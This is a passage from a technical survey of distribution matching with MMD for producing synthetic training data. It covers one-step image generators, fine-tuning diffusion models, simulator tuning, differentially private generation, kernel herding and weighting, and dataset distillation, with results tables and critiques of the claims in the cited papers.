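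Their remedy is to average the field over many bandwidths, with more weight on the finer ones. With a continuous range of bandwidths, the error falls exponentially in t if the target is smooth and already close to a uniform or standard normal distribution. The guarantee does not cover a finite set of bandwidths, which is all a computer can use. Deng and colleagues already combine fields at several values of τ, so the theorem matters mainly to anyone who uses one bandwidth throughout.

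### Plain MMD with a frozen reference

In the drifting experiments, each step compared the generated images with at most 64 real images of the class, although ImageNet has about 1,280 per class. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, argue that MMD is strong enough to train a good generator but had been badly estimated. Their method, iRDM, uses ordinary MMD with a Gaussian kernel and a median bandwidth, and estimates the attraction and the repulsion differently.

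The real data never change, so the method summarises all 1.28 million training images once, before training. It uses 4,096 Nyström landmarks to turn each image's features into 4,096 numbers, then averages these over the dataset. It computes the attraction from this fixed vector. For a batch of 5,120 generated images, this takes 21 million kernel values between images and landmarks, instead of the 6.6 billion needed to compare the batch with every real image. The repulsion is an exact sum over all pairs in the batch. The sum includes self-pairs, but these have no gradient, so they only weaken the repulsion by one part in 5,120.

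Feng and colleagues compared this with other measures on a known target, a two-turn spiral embedded in 64 dimensions. They trained the same small generator under each measure with batch sizes of 8, 32 and 128.

- Nyström MMD with a frozen reference traced the spiral most sharply at every batch size.
- Exact MMD did well with batches of 128, but worsened as the batch, and with it the real sample, became smaller.
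- The Fréchet distance never produced the spiral, because a mean and a covariance cannot describe one.
- Random Fourier features gave a diffuse cloud, and sliced Wasserstein lost parts of the curve at the smallest batch.
- Drifting collapsed at the largest batch.

#### The size of the generated batch

With the real side fixed, the remaining noise comes from the generated batch. A larger batch gives a better estimate but allows fewer updates in the same time. Memory would normally limit the batch to a few hundred images. Gradient caching avoids this limit by computing the gradient for the full batch in small chunks, using only as much memory as one chunk needs.

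Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a generator that others had trained, running each batch size for about 6,000 seconds and matching the features of a single encoder, DINOv2. They scored the result by dividing the sliced Wasserstein distance between generated images and real training images by the distance between real validation images and the same training images. A score of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the training images as the validation images are.

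| Batch size | Score on DINOv2 | Average score on 14 encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.927 | 2.085 |
| 512 | 2.067 | 2.521 |
| 1,280 | 1.429 | 2.061 |
| 2,560 | 1.363 | 2.053 |
| 5,120 | 1.253 | 2.006 |
| 10,240 | 1.285 | 2.027 |

With batches of 512, the generator got worse, even though it received the most updates. The best size was about 5,120, and the differences above 2,560 were small. The learning rate rose with the square root of the batch size, so the table does not fully isolate the effect of batch size. These results also come from fine-tuning, where the remaining errors are small and hard to estimate. Smaller batches may be enough early in training.

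#### Other training distances

The Fréchet distance can also be a training loss. According to Feng and colleagues, the version that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2026 computes the mean and covariance of the real features once, over the full dataset, and estimates those of the generated features partly from images made in earlier steps. Like iRDM, it has the advantage of a fixed reference, but matching only the mean and covariance can leave the images visibly flawed.

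Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the same generator for about 100 steps against DINOv2 features with each of six losses. On both evaluation measures, Nyström MMD ranked first, followed by MMD with random Fourier features, exact MMD, the Fréchet distance, sliced Wasserstein and drifting.

Drifting's last place should be read with some caution. The method was designed for training from scratch, and its usual learning rate made the pretrained generator worse, so the comparison used a rate 400 times lower. Deng and colleagues found that normalising the weights helped when training from scratch with 64 images per class. Both findings could be right, since the normalisation matters most for points far from the real data and a pretrained generator produces few of those.

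### Overfitting a single encoder

In the batch-size table, the score on DINOv2 improved by a third while the average over 14 encoders hardly changed. Feng and colleagues took this further by training against DINOv2 alone for 1,000 steps with batches of 5,120. The DINOv2 score fell from 1.81 to 1.01, practically the level of real images. Some pictures, including one of a lizard, had become hard to tell from photographs, but a typewriter still had an impossible arrangement of keys.

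Earlier work had driven generators below the real-data score on older encoders such as InceptionV3. DINOv2 is much richer than those encoders, so Feng and colleagues conclude that the problem is relying on any single encoder, not the crudeness of the older ones. Averaging over classes may also contribute. Typewriters are one of ImageNet's thousand classes, so a fault confined to them hardly changes MMD².

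To fix this, they match ten encoders at once. For each encoder, they measure how far the score is above its real-data level. Encoders already at that level get no weight, and the others share a fixed total, with the worst getting the most. In a 100-step test, this weighting gave almost the same average score as equal weights (1.88 against 1.90), but it reduced the worst encoder's score from 4.83 to 3.49, compared with 4.06 for equal weights.

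The full method started from a generator already fine-tuned with the Fréchet loss. That generator scored better than real images on three of the 14 encoders and averaged 2.05 over all of them. After 4,000 more steps, the average was 1.30. The score also fell on the four encoders not used in training, from 1.98 to 1.54. The ten used in training averaged about 1.2, so some overfitting remains.

A generator can match the distribution of images without matching each image to its prompt, much as matched inputs can carry the wrong labels. Feng and colleagues therefore joined the features of each image to those of its caption and matched the pairs. They used this method to turn FLUX.2 klein, a text-to-image model that takes four steps, into a one-step model. On GenEval, a test of whether images follow their prompts, the one-step model scored 0.826, against 0.801 when they matched images alone and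 0.794 for the four-step original. The gain was largest for prompts that assign colours to particular objects. The reference was about 300,000 images from the four-step model, selected for quality and accuracy, rather than real data, so the result doesn't measure closeness to P.

These scores all measure properties of the images, and none of the experiments trained a model on them. PickScore, a model of human preferences, rated iRDM's images above real photographs in 63.6% of comparisons, so it measures appeal rather than similarity to real data. For a training set, recall is more relevant, because it is the share of real images that have a similar generated one. The larger drifting model had a recall of 0.62, against 0.57 and 0.59 for two diffusion models that take 250 steps, so its low FID did not come from producing only a few kinds of image. These results don't show whether a classifier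 would learn more from its images, and Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues found that polished pictures can make very poor training data.

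## Adapting a generator so that its output serves as training data

The most direct way to judge a generator of training data is to train a learner on its output and measure the learner's accuracy on real data. A few studies have done this for generators trained with and without a matching term. Adding the term usually improved accuracy, but other changes to the generator often improved it much more.

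### A matching term for a diffusion model

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Fake*, adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to ImageNet. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Each training step adds random noise to a real image, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy result. Let e_i be the prediction error on image i in a batch of N. The usual diffusion loss is the mean of the squared errors, and it is never smaller than the squared mean:

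‖(1/N) Σ e_i‖² ≤ (1/N) Σ ‖e_i‖².

The squared mean of a set of errors is never larger than the mean of their squares. For errors of 3 and −1, the squared mean is 1 and the mean of the squares is 5. Yuan and colleagues treat the squared mean as the MMD² between real and synthetic images. On that reading, ordinary diffusion training, which minimizes the mean of the squares, already reduces an upper bound on MMD². They also add the squared mean to the loss, with a weight of 0.05, to tighten the match.

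The inequality is correct, but its left side is far weaker than MMD with a characteristic kernel. The left side compares only batch averages, so it is an MMD with a linear kernel, which gives the wide simulator a discrepancy of zero. The "synthetic" points are the network's reconstructions of the same real images from their noisy versions, not images generated from scratch.

The added term also repeats something that is already in the loss. Writing ē for the average error, we can split the diffusion loss exactly:

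(1/N) Σ ‖e_i‖² = ‖ē‖² + (1/N) Σ ‖e_i − ē‖².

The matching term therefore already has a weight of 1, and the addition raises this to 1.05. If the errors on different images are independent and average zero, ‖ē‖² is about 1/N of the loss, so for a batch of 64 the extra term is less than a thousandth of the total. A network flexible enough to minimise the diffusion loss exactly would have errors that average zero, so the extra term would not change its solution. The term can matter only because real networks have limited capacity and training.

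### What raised the accuracy

Yuan and colleagues made three other changes. They fine-tuned the generator on the target dataset with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They added visual guidance by putting the average CLIP features of a class's real images into the prompt alongside a caption. They also started generation from an encoded real image with noise added, instead of from pure noise.

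A ResNet-50 trained on 1.3 million synthetic images, as many as ImageNet has real ones, reached 70.9% accuracy on real photographs. Accuracy rose to 72.9% with twice as many synthetic images, 74.5% with five times as many and 76.0% with ten times as many. Training on the real images gave 79.6%, and adding an equal number of synthetic images to them gave 79.9%. Earlier methods that changed only the prompts of the same generator had reached 42.9% and 54.1%, so this was a large advance in 2023.

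Their ablation on ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) and ImageNet-100 (a hundred) measures each contribution separately. The figures are percentage accuracies on real images, for equal numbers of synthetic and real training images.

| Generator | ImageNette, start from noise | ImageNette, start from real images | ImageNet-100, start from noise | ImageNet-100, start from real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
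| No fine-tuning | 79.8 | 88.0 | 66.0 | 76.3 |
| Fine-tuning with the diffusion loss | 80.8 | 88.7 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Fine-tuning with the matching term | 81.2 | 88.9 | 73.8 | 79.8 |
| Fine-tuning with visual guidance | 82.3 | 89.5 | 74.0 | 79.3 |
| Fine-tuning with both | 82.9 | 90.5 | 75.1 | 80.0 |

Starting from real images, without fine-tuning, raised accuracy by 8.2 points on ImageNette and 10.3 on ImageNet-100, about three quarters of the gain from all the changes together. Adding the matching term to ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 0.4 and 0.5 points, respectively.

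Adding the matching term helped in all eight comparisons in the table, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. On ImageNette the gain is hard to tell from chance. The test set has 1,000 images, so 0.4 points is four images, and repeated runs of the full method had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. On ImageNet-100 the standard deviation was 0.1, so the gain there is probably real, though small.

Starting from real images reduces the difference between Q and P by using information from one real image in each generated one. A partly noised photograph keeps some of its layout and colour, so the generated set has much of the variety of the real one. Fine-tuning supplies some of the same information, which would explain why it added 7.3 points on ImageNet-100 when generation started from noise and only 2.0 when it started from real images. Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen used a similar idea in 2026, steering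 each generated image with the features of a real one.

The classifier trained on synthetic data alone, but the generator used the labelled real images for its captions, class averages and starting points. The method is therefore closer to a strong form of augmentation than to a replacement for collecting data.

#### The privacy claim

Yuan and colleagues also argue that training on their synthetic images protects the privacy of the real ones. They tested this with a membership inference attack, which uses a trained classifier to infer whether a given image was in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they report that the attack identified 0.01% of the training images when the classifier was trained on real data and 0.001% when it was trained on synthetic data.

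Random guessing would identify 0.1%. By the printed figures, the attack did worse than chance even against the classifier trained on real images, so the comparison is not evidence that the synthetic images are safer. The generator learned from about 6,400 images in this test, and 0.001% of that is a small fraction of one image.

They describe fine-tuning the generator on those images but do not say whether generation also started from them. If it did not, the test leaves out the step that contributed most of the accuracy and would be the most likely to leak. They also used a copy-detection network to find the closest matches and saw no near-copies among them, but a visual check cannot rule out subtler leaks.

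### Matching terms in newer text-to-image work

*Real-Fake* used a generator from 2022. According to *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026), work on improving synthetic images for classification has mostly relied on fine-tuning the generator towards the target data, conditioning it on real images and writing better prompts.

*MMD Guidance* (2026) uses an actual MMD between samples to steer a pretrained diffusion model towards a reference set during sampling, so the model needs no fine-tuning. On a mixture of eight normal distributions, it had lower Fréchet and kernel distances than the methods it was compared with. These distances don't measure how well a learner trained on the samples would perform.

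There is also some evidence that matching the wrong statistics hurts. *When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to recreate a classifier's training data from the classifier alone. Adding a loss that matched the statistics of the whole dataset often produced images that mixed several classes, which made the classes harder to separate. The same danger arises when an encoder matches inputs without regard to labels. Few studies so far seem to have tested how adding a matching term to the newest text-to-image models affects a learner's accuracy.

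### Tuning a simulator

Simulators have an advantage over image generators because their labels come from the scene. If a simulated car moves, its bounding box moves with it. But gradients cannot pass directly through most renderers.

Kar, Prakash and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Sim*, found a way around this. A hand-written set of rules draws a scene, such as a road with cars, trees and houses. A small network then changes the objects' attributes, such as position and rotation, but does not add or remove objects. A graphics engine renders the result, and the loss is the MMD² between rendered and real images, with a Gaussian kernel on features from the InceptionV3 network. The gradient reaches the small network in four steps:

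1. Backpropagate from MMD² through InceptionV3 to get the derivative with respect to each pixel.
2. Change one attribute a by a small amount h, render the scene again, and compute (R(a + h) − R(a))/h, where R is the rendered image. This estimates how each pixel responds to the attribute.
3. Multiply the two sets of derivatives pixel by pixel and add them up, which gives the derivative of MMD² with respect to the attribute.
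4. Backpropagate from the attributes to the network's weights.

Step 2 needs at least one extra rendering per attribute, so a scene with 20 cars and three adjustable attributes each needs at least 60. To limit the amount of rendering, Kar and colleagues tuned the cars first, then the camera, and then the surroundings. The estimated gradients were noisy but good enough for training.

In a test with a known mismatch, the rules produced upright handwritten digits, while the target digits were rotated by 90 degrees. A classifier trained on the original output had 14.8% accuracy on the target digits, and one trained on the tuned output had 99.5%. These runs used labelled target images as well as MMD, but Kar and colleagues note that MMD alone could solve the task.

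The gains were smaller on KITTI, a set of real street scenes filmed from a car in Karlsruhe. A detector trained on images from the original simulator had an average precision for cars of 62.2 to 63.7 out of 100 across KITTI's three difficulty levels. Matching with MMD raised this by 2.2 to 3.8 points, nearly all of it from tuning the cars. Kar and colleagues then added a second objective, which trained the detector on the simulated images and rewarded scenes that improved its score on 100 labelled real images. This added at most a further 0.8 points.

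Those 100 labelled images also determined when the MMD stage stopped, so the result did not come from unlabelled data alone. At the middle difficulty level, fine-tuning the detector on the same images raised its score from 63.7 to 72.7 with the original simulator and from 66.3 to 73.9 with the tuned one, reducing the tuned simulator's advantage from 2.6 points to 1.2.

Matching the images did not always produce a correct scene. Because the network could not remove extra cars, it sometimes placed two cars in exactly the same spot, leaving only one visible.

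### Private synthetic data

Hospitals and other organisations may want to share synthetic data because they cannot share the real records. Differential privacy gives a formal limit on what such a release can reveal. A random procedure M is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, one record can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from the small allowance δ. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak.

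The standard way to train a network privately is DP-SGD, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise at every step. Every step uses the private data again, so the privacy loss accumulates, and larger networks need more noise in total.

#### Why a fixed average helps

*DP-MERF* (Harder, Adamczewski and Park, 2020) avoids this by using the form of MMD based on random Fourier features, in which only one of the two average feature vectors depends on the real data. It computes that average once, adds noise to it and trains the generator against the noisy version. Further processing of a private release loses no privacy, so training can go on for any number of steps. iRDM also fixes the real average in advance, but to get a better estimate.

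Every feature vector has length 1, so replacing one of m records moves the average by at most 2/m. The noise on each coordinate then has standard deviation 2σ/m, where σ = √(2 log(1.25/δ))/ε is sufficient for ε up to 1. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is 4.8. For 60,000 images and 10,000 features, the noise vector has length about 0.016, while the sampling error of the average is at most about 0.004. The noise shrinks as 1/m and the bound on the sampling error only as 1/√m, so the two would be equal at about a million images.

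For labelled data, DP-MERF computes a separate average for each class but divides by the total number of records rather than the number in that class. With ten equally common classes, each class's vector is a tenth as large but receives the same amount of noise, so the noise is ten times larger relative to the signal.

In the original experiments, 12 kinds of classifier trained on synthetic data at ε = 1 averaged 65% accuracy on real MNIST digits, compared with 87% when trained on real data. On FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, they averaged 61% with synthetic data and 78% with real data. Three GAN-based methods reached only 39% to 53% on the two datasets, with much weaker privacy (ε of about 10).

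#### Better features

Random features of pixels do not describe complicated images well. *Pre-trained Perceptual Features Improve Differentially Private Image Generation* (Harder, Jalali Asadabadi and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with features from a network pretrained on public images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, a classifier trained on the synthetic images reached 53.0% accuracy on real ones, compared with 13.2% for DP-MERF and 88.3% for real training data. DP-MERF did about as well with privacy noise as without it, so its random features, rather than the noise, limited its accuracy.

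A generator that trains for too long on a fixed noisy average starts to fit the noise. At ε = 1, the FID of the labelled CIFAR-10 images was 56.5 when Harder and colleagues used a second private average to choose when to stop training, and 198.6 at the end of training.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DPImageBench*, reran twelve private generators under a common protocol. They chose each classifier by its accuracy on separate validation images, with noise added for privacy. Choosing it by accuracy on the real test set, as several earlier papers had done, violates the privacy guarantee and inflates the results. The table gives accuracy on real images, in per cent.

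| Method | Where the noise goes | FashionMNIST, ε = 1 | FashionMNIST, ε = 10 | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MERF | Average Fourier features | 62.2 | 62.2 | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| DP-NTK | Average features from a network's gradients | 64.4 | 76.3 | 17.0 | 28.2 |
| DP-Kernel | The MMD loss during training | 68.4 | 70.0 | 26.4 | 25.1 |
| DPDM | Gradients of a diffusion model | 76.4 | 85.6 | 28.9 | 36.8 |
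| PrivImage | The same, after pretraining on selected public images | 79.9 | 87.1 | 74.5 | 78.4 |

DP-MERF's accuracy barely changes with ε, as we would expect if its features are what limit it. Methods that add noise to a few summary statistics are therefore relatively strong when privacy is strict, and Gong and colleagues found that they beat DP-SGD at budgets such as ε = 0.2. The table also casts doubt on some earlier comparisons. *Differentially Private Neural Tangent Kernels for Privacy-Preserving Data Generation* (2023) reported a better FID for DP-NTK than for DP-MERF on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10 (107 against 141), but in the benchmark DP-NTK's FID was worse (347 against 214) and its accuracy slightly lower.

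Public data helped far more on CIFAR-10 than any choice of kernel. PrivImage also does a kind of matching, in which it estimates, with noise, which kinds of content occur in the private images and pretrains on public images with similar content. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, PrivImage reached 74.5%, compared with 59.3% for a method that pretrained on the whole public dataset. On the other six datasets the difference was much smaller, and the other method sometimes did better.

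#### Matching as a warm-up for a diffusion model

The clearest recent test of a matching step comes from Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Easy to Hard++*. Their method, FETA-Pro, combines DP-MERF with a diffusion model and uses no public data:

1. Average small groups of private images, add noise, and train the diffusion model on these blurry "central images".
2. Compute DP-MERF's noisy average of Fourier features and train a one-step generator to match it.
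3. Continue training the diffusion model on images from that generator.
4. Finish with DP-SGD on the private images themselves.

The three uses of private data share one privacy budget, so the matching step leaves less of it for the other two. The comparisons are DPDM, which has only the last step, and DP-FETA, which has the first and last. These are the percentage accuracies on real images at ε = 1. The CelebA task is to classify faces by gender, and Camelyon is a set of medical images.

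| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPDM | 89.2 | 76.4 | 28.9 | 74.5 | 80.6 |
| DP-FETA (central images) | 95.6 | 81.7 | 35.1 | 82.3 | 77.3 |
| FETA-Pro (central images and matching) | 97.3 | 83.4 | 37.9 | 90.0 | 84.0 |

The matching step added 4.1 points on average, ranging from 1.7 to 7.7 across datasets. At ε = 10 it added only 1.5 points on average, probably because DP-SGD can then learn more from the images directly.

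The separate one-step generator was necessary. When Gong and colleagues trained the diffusion model directly on the noisy Fourier features instead, they got the worst results of the versions they compared. The private average describes clean images, but a diffusion model trains on images at every noise level, and the averages for the noisy images are unknown.

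## Selecting, weighting or optimising a set of synthetic examples

One can select, weight or alter a generator's examples instead of adjusting the generator. The discrepancy is then the distance between the real data and the resulting finite set of examples.

### Picking examples one at a time

Kernel herding, which Chen, Welling and Smola (2012), in *Super-Samples from Kernel Herding*, introduced, builds a set greedily. Suppose it already contains T examples y₁, …, y_T. The next pick is the candidate y with the highest value of

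E k(x, y) − (1/(T + 1)) Σ k(y, y_t).

The first term is the average similarity of y to the real data. The second penalises similarity to examples already in the set. If k(y, y) is the same for every candidate, this pick gives the lowest MMD possible from a single addition.

Suppose the wide simulator produced the seven readings −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the real data follow N(0, 1). With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the average similarity of a reading t to the real data is 0.707 exp(−t²/4). The table gives each candidate's value at the first three picks.

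| Candidate | Pick 1 | Pick 2 | Pick 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.075 | 0.069 | 0.071 |
| −2 | 0.260 | 0.192 | 0.211 |
| −1 | 0.551 | 0.247 | **0.303** |
| 0 | **0.707** | 0.207 | 0.172 |
| 1 | 0.551 | **0.247** | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.260 | 0.192 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.069 | 0.026 |
| MMD² after the pick | 0.163 | 0.123 | 0.0047 |

The second pick is a tie, broken here in favour of 1, and the third is then −1. All seven readings together have an MMD² of 0.190, forty times that of the three picks. Three random readings from the real instrument would have an average MMD² of 0.141, and it would take about 90 of them to match the three picks. A fourth pick would be 0 again and would raise MMD² to 0.015, because herding cannot undo earlier choices.

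Chen and colleagues prove that herding's MMD falls as 1/T, compared with 1/√T for random draws. Herding in effect tracks the difference between T μ_P and the sum of the feature vectors chosen so far, and each pick is the candidate that best cancels this difference. If the difference stays bounded, dividing it by T gives the 1/T rate. It stays bounded if a small ball around μ_P fits inside the set of averages that the candidates can produce. No such ball exists in an infinite-dimensional feature space, so for a Gaussian kernel the proof strictly covers only finite pools.

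When the candidates are synthetic and the target is real, the target's mean embedding μ_P usually lies outside the set of averages that can be formed from the pool. MMD then levels off at the distance from μ_P to the nearest of these averages.

In their largest experiment, Chen and colleagues used herding to select from 100,000 sampled versions of a spam filter, whose predictions they wanted to average. About 20 herded versions classified as accurately as all 100,000, while random selection needed about 200. The error in the predicted probabilities fell roughly as T^(−0.75), slower than the theorem's rate but faster than with random sampling. They also suggested using herding to choose which examples to label, but according to *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024), few people have done so.

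### Weighting the examples

Kernel mean matching, which dates from 2006, keeps every synthetic example and gives each one a weight. With m synthetic examples y_i and n real ones x_j, it solves

minimise over w: ‖ (1/m) Σ w_i φ(y_i) − (1/n) Σ φ(x_j) ‖²,

where no weight may be negative and the average weight must stay close to 1. Expanding the square gives

(1/m²) Σ w_i w_j k(y_i, y_j) − (2/m) Σ w_i s_i + constant,

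where s_i is the average similarity of y_i to the real examples. This is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve, and *Covariate shift and local learning by distribution matching* points out that the method never has to estimate either distribution. The learner then multiplies the loss on example i by w_i. The kernel-norm bound applies as before, with the weighted synthetic error and the weighted MMD, and it still requires real and synthetic data to share a labelling rule.

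We can weight each of the seven readings in proportion to the real density. The reading 0 then gets 40% of the total weight, ±1 get 24% each, ±2 get 5% each and ±3 get 0.4% each. This reduces MMD² from 0.190 to about 0.000002, but it also reduces the effective sample size from 7 to 3.5. The effective sample size is usually measured as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.

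When the pool covers the real data poorly, weighting cannot fill the gaps, and the weights themselves can be misleading. If the simulator had produced only the readings 1, 2 and 3, the best weights that sum to 1 would be 78% on 1, nothing on 2 and 22% on 3, and MMD² would still be 0.39. The reading 3 gets a large weight, even though the real instrument rarely goes that high, because 3 differs more from 1 than 2 does and so lowers the similarity of the synthetic set to itself.

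*KMM-CP* (2026) tests kernel mean matching on a target distribution with regions where source data are scarce. Weights from a classifier that separates source from target data reduced the effective sample size. Kernel mean matching lowered MMD, and a selective version also kept the effective sample size stable.

The theory of when weighting helps is unsettled. An alternative to weighting is the plug-in method, which fits a predictor on the source data and averages its predictions over the target inputs. *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift* (2012) concludes from its error bounds that kernel mean matching is better than the plug-in method. The convergence rate of kernel mean matching depends on the smoothness of the true function and the capacity of the kernel. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that, in a simple case where the model class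 contains the truth, the standard analysis shows no asymptotic advantage for kernel mean matching over the plug-in method. It acknowledges that kernel mean matching often does better in practice and calls for a finer analysis to explain why.

### Optimising the pixels

Dataset distillation, also called dataset condensation, optimises the pixels of the synthetic images directly. The aim is to produce a tiny training set from which a network can learn almost as much as from the full one. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, a typical synthetic set has 10 images per class, or 0.2% of the original number.

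Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, proposed doing this by matching features. The procedure starts from a few randomly chosen real images per class, which become the synthetic set, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a small network with random weights and remove its output layer. The network gets no training.
2. For each class, take a batch of real images and a batch of the synthetic images of that class.
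3. Apply the same random augmentation, such as a particular crop or flip, to both batches.
4. Pass both through the network and compute the squared distance between the two average feature vectors.
5. Add up these distances over the classes, backpropagate to the synthetic pixels and adjust them.

The labels stay fixed throughout, so the matching is class by class from the start.

The earlier *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2021) compares the gradients that real and synthetic images produce in a network's weights. It must differentiate through a gradient to adjust the pixels, and must also keep training the network. Trajectory matching trains a network on the synthetic images for many steps, compares the resulting weights with those from training on real images, and backpropagates through all the steps, which requires keeping them in memory. Distribution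 matching needs one forward and one backward pass through an untrained network.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *M3D*, condensed 100 ImageNet classes to 10 images each. A strong gradient-matching method took 141 hours and Zhao and Bilen's method took 2.8. Classifiers trained on the results reached 46.7% accuracy with gradient matching but only 22.3% with Zhao and Bilen's method.

Images from distribution matching also depend less on the network used to make them. On CIFAR-10 with 10 images per class, the gradient-matching method DSA reached 52.1% accuracy on the small convolutional network used to make the images, but 32.9% on a ResNet-10. The accuracy of Zhao and Bilen's method fell from 48.9% to 42.3%.

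### The linear-kernel criticism

The distance in step 4 is an MMD with a linear kernel on the features, so it compares only their means. Wu and colleagues argue that comparing only means is the main weakness of most later methods too. They add that many papers wrongly call this loss the mean squared error, even though it doesn't compare paired values.

The criticism is less damaging to the original method than it looks. Averaged over random networks g_θ, the loss equals an MMD with the kernel

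k(x, y) = E_θ ⟨g_θ(x), g_θ(y)⟩,

which can be strongly non-linear in the images. Random Fourier features, for example, amount to a one-layer random network with sine and cosine units, and matching their means over many draws minimises a Gaussian-kernel MMD. The criticism applies with more force to methods that match means in a handful of trained networks, as many later ones do.

#### M3D

Zhang and colleagues first showed that matching only the means of the features leaves the real and synthetic distributions mismatched. On CIFAR-10 with 10 images per class, adding a penalty on variances to Zhao and Bilen's loss raised accuracy from 48.9% to 52.1%, and a further penalty on skewness raised it to 53.9%. Their method, M3D, replaces the linear kernel on the features with a Gaussian one and reached 63.5%.

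Besides changing the kernel, M3D takes five steps with each random network instead of one. It also uses factoring, which cuts each synthetic image into four smaller ones and enlarges them for training, so ten images per class become forty at lower resolution with no extra storage. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the Gaussian kernel with a linear or polynomial one and changed nothing else, accuracy hardly changed. M3D also matched the means far better than the method that matches only the means, which suggests that the improvement came at least as much from better optimisation as from matching higher moments.

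Wu and colleagues attribute the lack of difference between the Gaussian and linear kernels to the kernel's scale. They argue that at the default setting, a Gaussian kernel is almost linear in a high-dimensional feature space. In their experiments, the Gaussian kernel clearly beat the linear one once they had tuned the scale, but did badly when the scale was very small or very large. They recommend rescaling the features first, which let them use one setting for every dataset.

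#### NCFM

*Dataset Distillation with Neural Characteristic Function* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the characteristic-function form of MMD by learning which frequencies to compare. The method draws frequencies from a mixture of normals set by a small network. It trains the network to make the discrepancy as large as possible and the synthetic images to make it small. The discrepancy averages the absolute differences between the characteristic functions, whereas MMD² averages the squared differences.

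NCFM reached 71.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10 images per class, compared with 84.8% for the full dataset. On CIFAR-100 with 50 images per class, it took 1.4 seconds and 2 GB of memory per step, while the only trajectory-matching method in the comparison that did not run out of memory took 28 seconds and 44 GB.

### Rare classes

Real datasets often have a long tail of rare classes. The long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 reproduces this by discarding images. At an imbalance of 200, the largest class keeps 5,000 images and the smallest only 25. Distillation methods designed for balanced data can fail badly here. Wu and colleagues put Zhao and Bilen's method at 49.9% at this imbalance, no better than picking real images at random. (That is the random-selection score for 50 images per class. They give no separate figure for the method at 10.)

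Their own method, CSDM, uses the frequency form of MMD with a fixed Gaussian kernel and splits the difference at each frequency into two parts:

|φ_P − φ_Q|² = (|φ_P| − |φ_Q|)² + 2|φ_P||φ_Q|(1 − cos Δ),

where Δ is the angle between the two complex numbers. The first part compares their lengths, or amplitudes, and the second their phases. If Q is a shifted copy of P, only the phases differ. If Q has the same centre as P but a wider spread, as with the wide simulator, only the amplitudes do.

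Wu and colleagues associate amplitude with diversity and phase with the realism of individual images. CSDM weights amplitude more heavily for common classes, where the danger is losing variety, and phase more heavily for rare ones, because 25 images give little information about how varied a class is. Accuracy was highest with a weight of about 0.7 to 0.9 on amplitude for common classes and on phase for rare ones, and reversing the weights lowered it.

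These are the accuracies at an imbalance of 200 with 10 images per class:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random real images | 32.5 |
| Gradient matching | 35.6 |
| IDM, which matches means | 47.0 |
| LAD, designed for long-tailed data | 52.2 |
| CSDM | 65.3 |

CSDM's accuracy also fell less as the rarest classes shrank. At an imbalance of 10, where the smallest class has 500 images, it reached 71.0%, only 5.7 points more.

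### Larger sets

Optimising pixels works less well as the set grows, because the computation grows with it and unconstrained pixels tend to pick up high-frequency noise that other networks cannot use. *Beyond Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model instead, so that every synthetic example is a plausible image.

Their argument for this assumes a simple model of learning, in which a network memorises its training examples and is more likely to classify a new example correctly the more similar that example is to one of them under some kernel. Under this assumption, they show that distillation is equivalent to matching distributions, which is what diffusion models are trained to do. The equivalence depends on this model, which leaves out much of what networks learn.

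Even if a generator reproduced the real distribution perfectly, a small random sample from it would not match that distribution exactly. Herding reduces this kind of sampling error by choosing among existing examples. Liu and colleagues instead optimise the diffusion model's starting noise so that the resulting images represent the target better as a set. They argue that neither fine-tuning nor steering the generator can remove the sampling error.

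They also find a limit to synthetic sets. Large datasets contain many examples unlike any others, and a synthetic image that covers one of them covers little else, so keeping the real example is more efficient. Their method therefore mixes selected real examples into larger sets, a step they call doping. This cuts datasets almost in half with no loss of accuracy, but that is much milder compression than 10 images per class, and the resulting dataset is not purely synthetic.

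### Test data from an unseen domain

All of these methods assume that the available real data come from P. *Channel-masked Asymmetric Distribution Matching for Cross-Domain Generalized Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. One of its datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Liu, Xu and colleagues distilled three of these styles into 10 images per class and tested on the fourth.

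A classifier trained on images from mean matching reached 32.8% accuracy, averaged over the four choices of test style, compared with 19.3% for random real images and 49.3% for all the real images in the three training styles. Mean matching reached 48.2% when all four styles were available for both distillation and testing. Faithful matching contributes to the lower accuracy on an unseen style because it copies the style of the source images along with their content.

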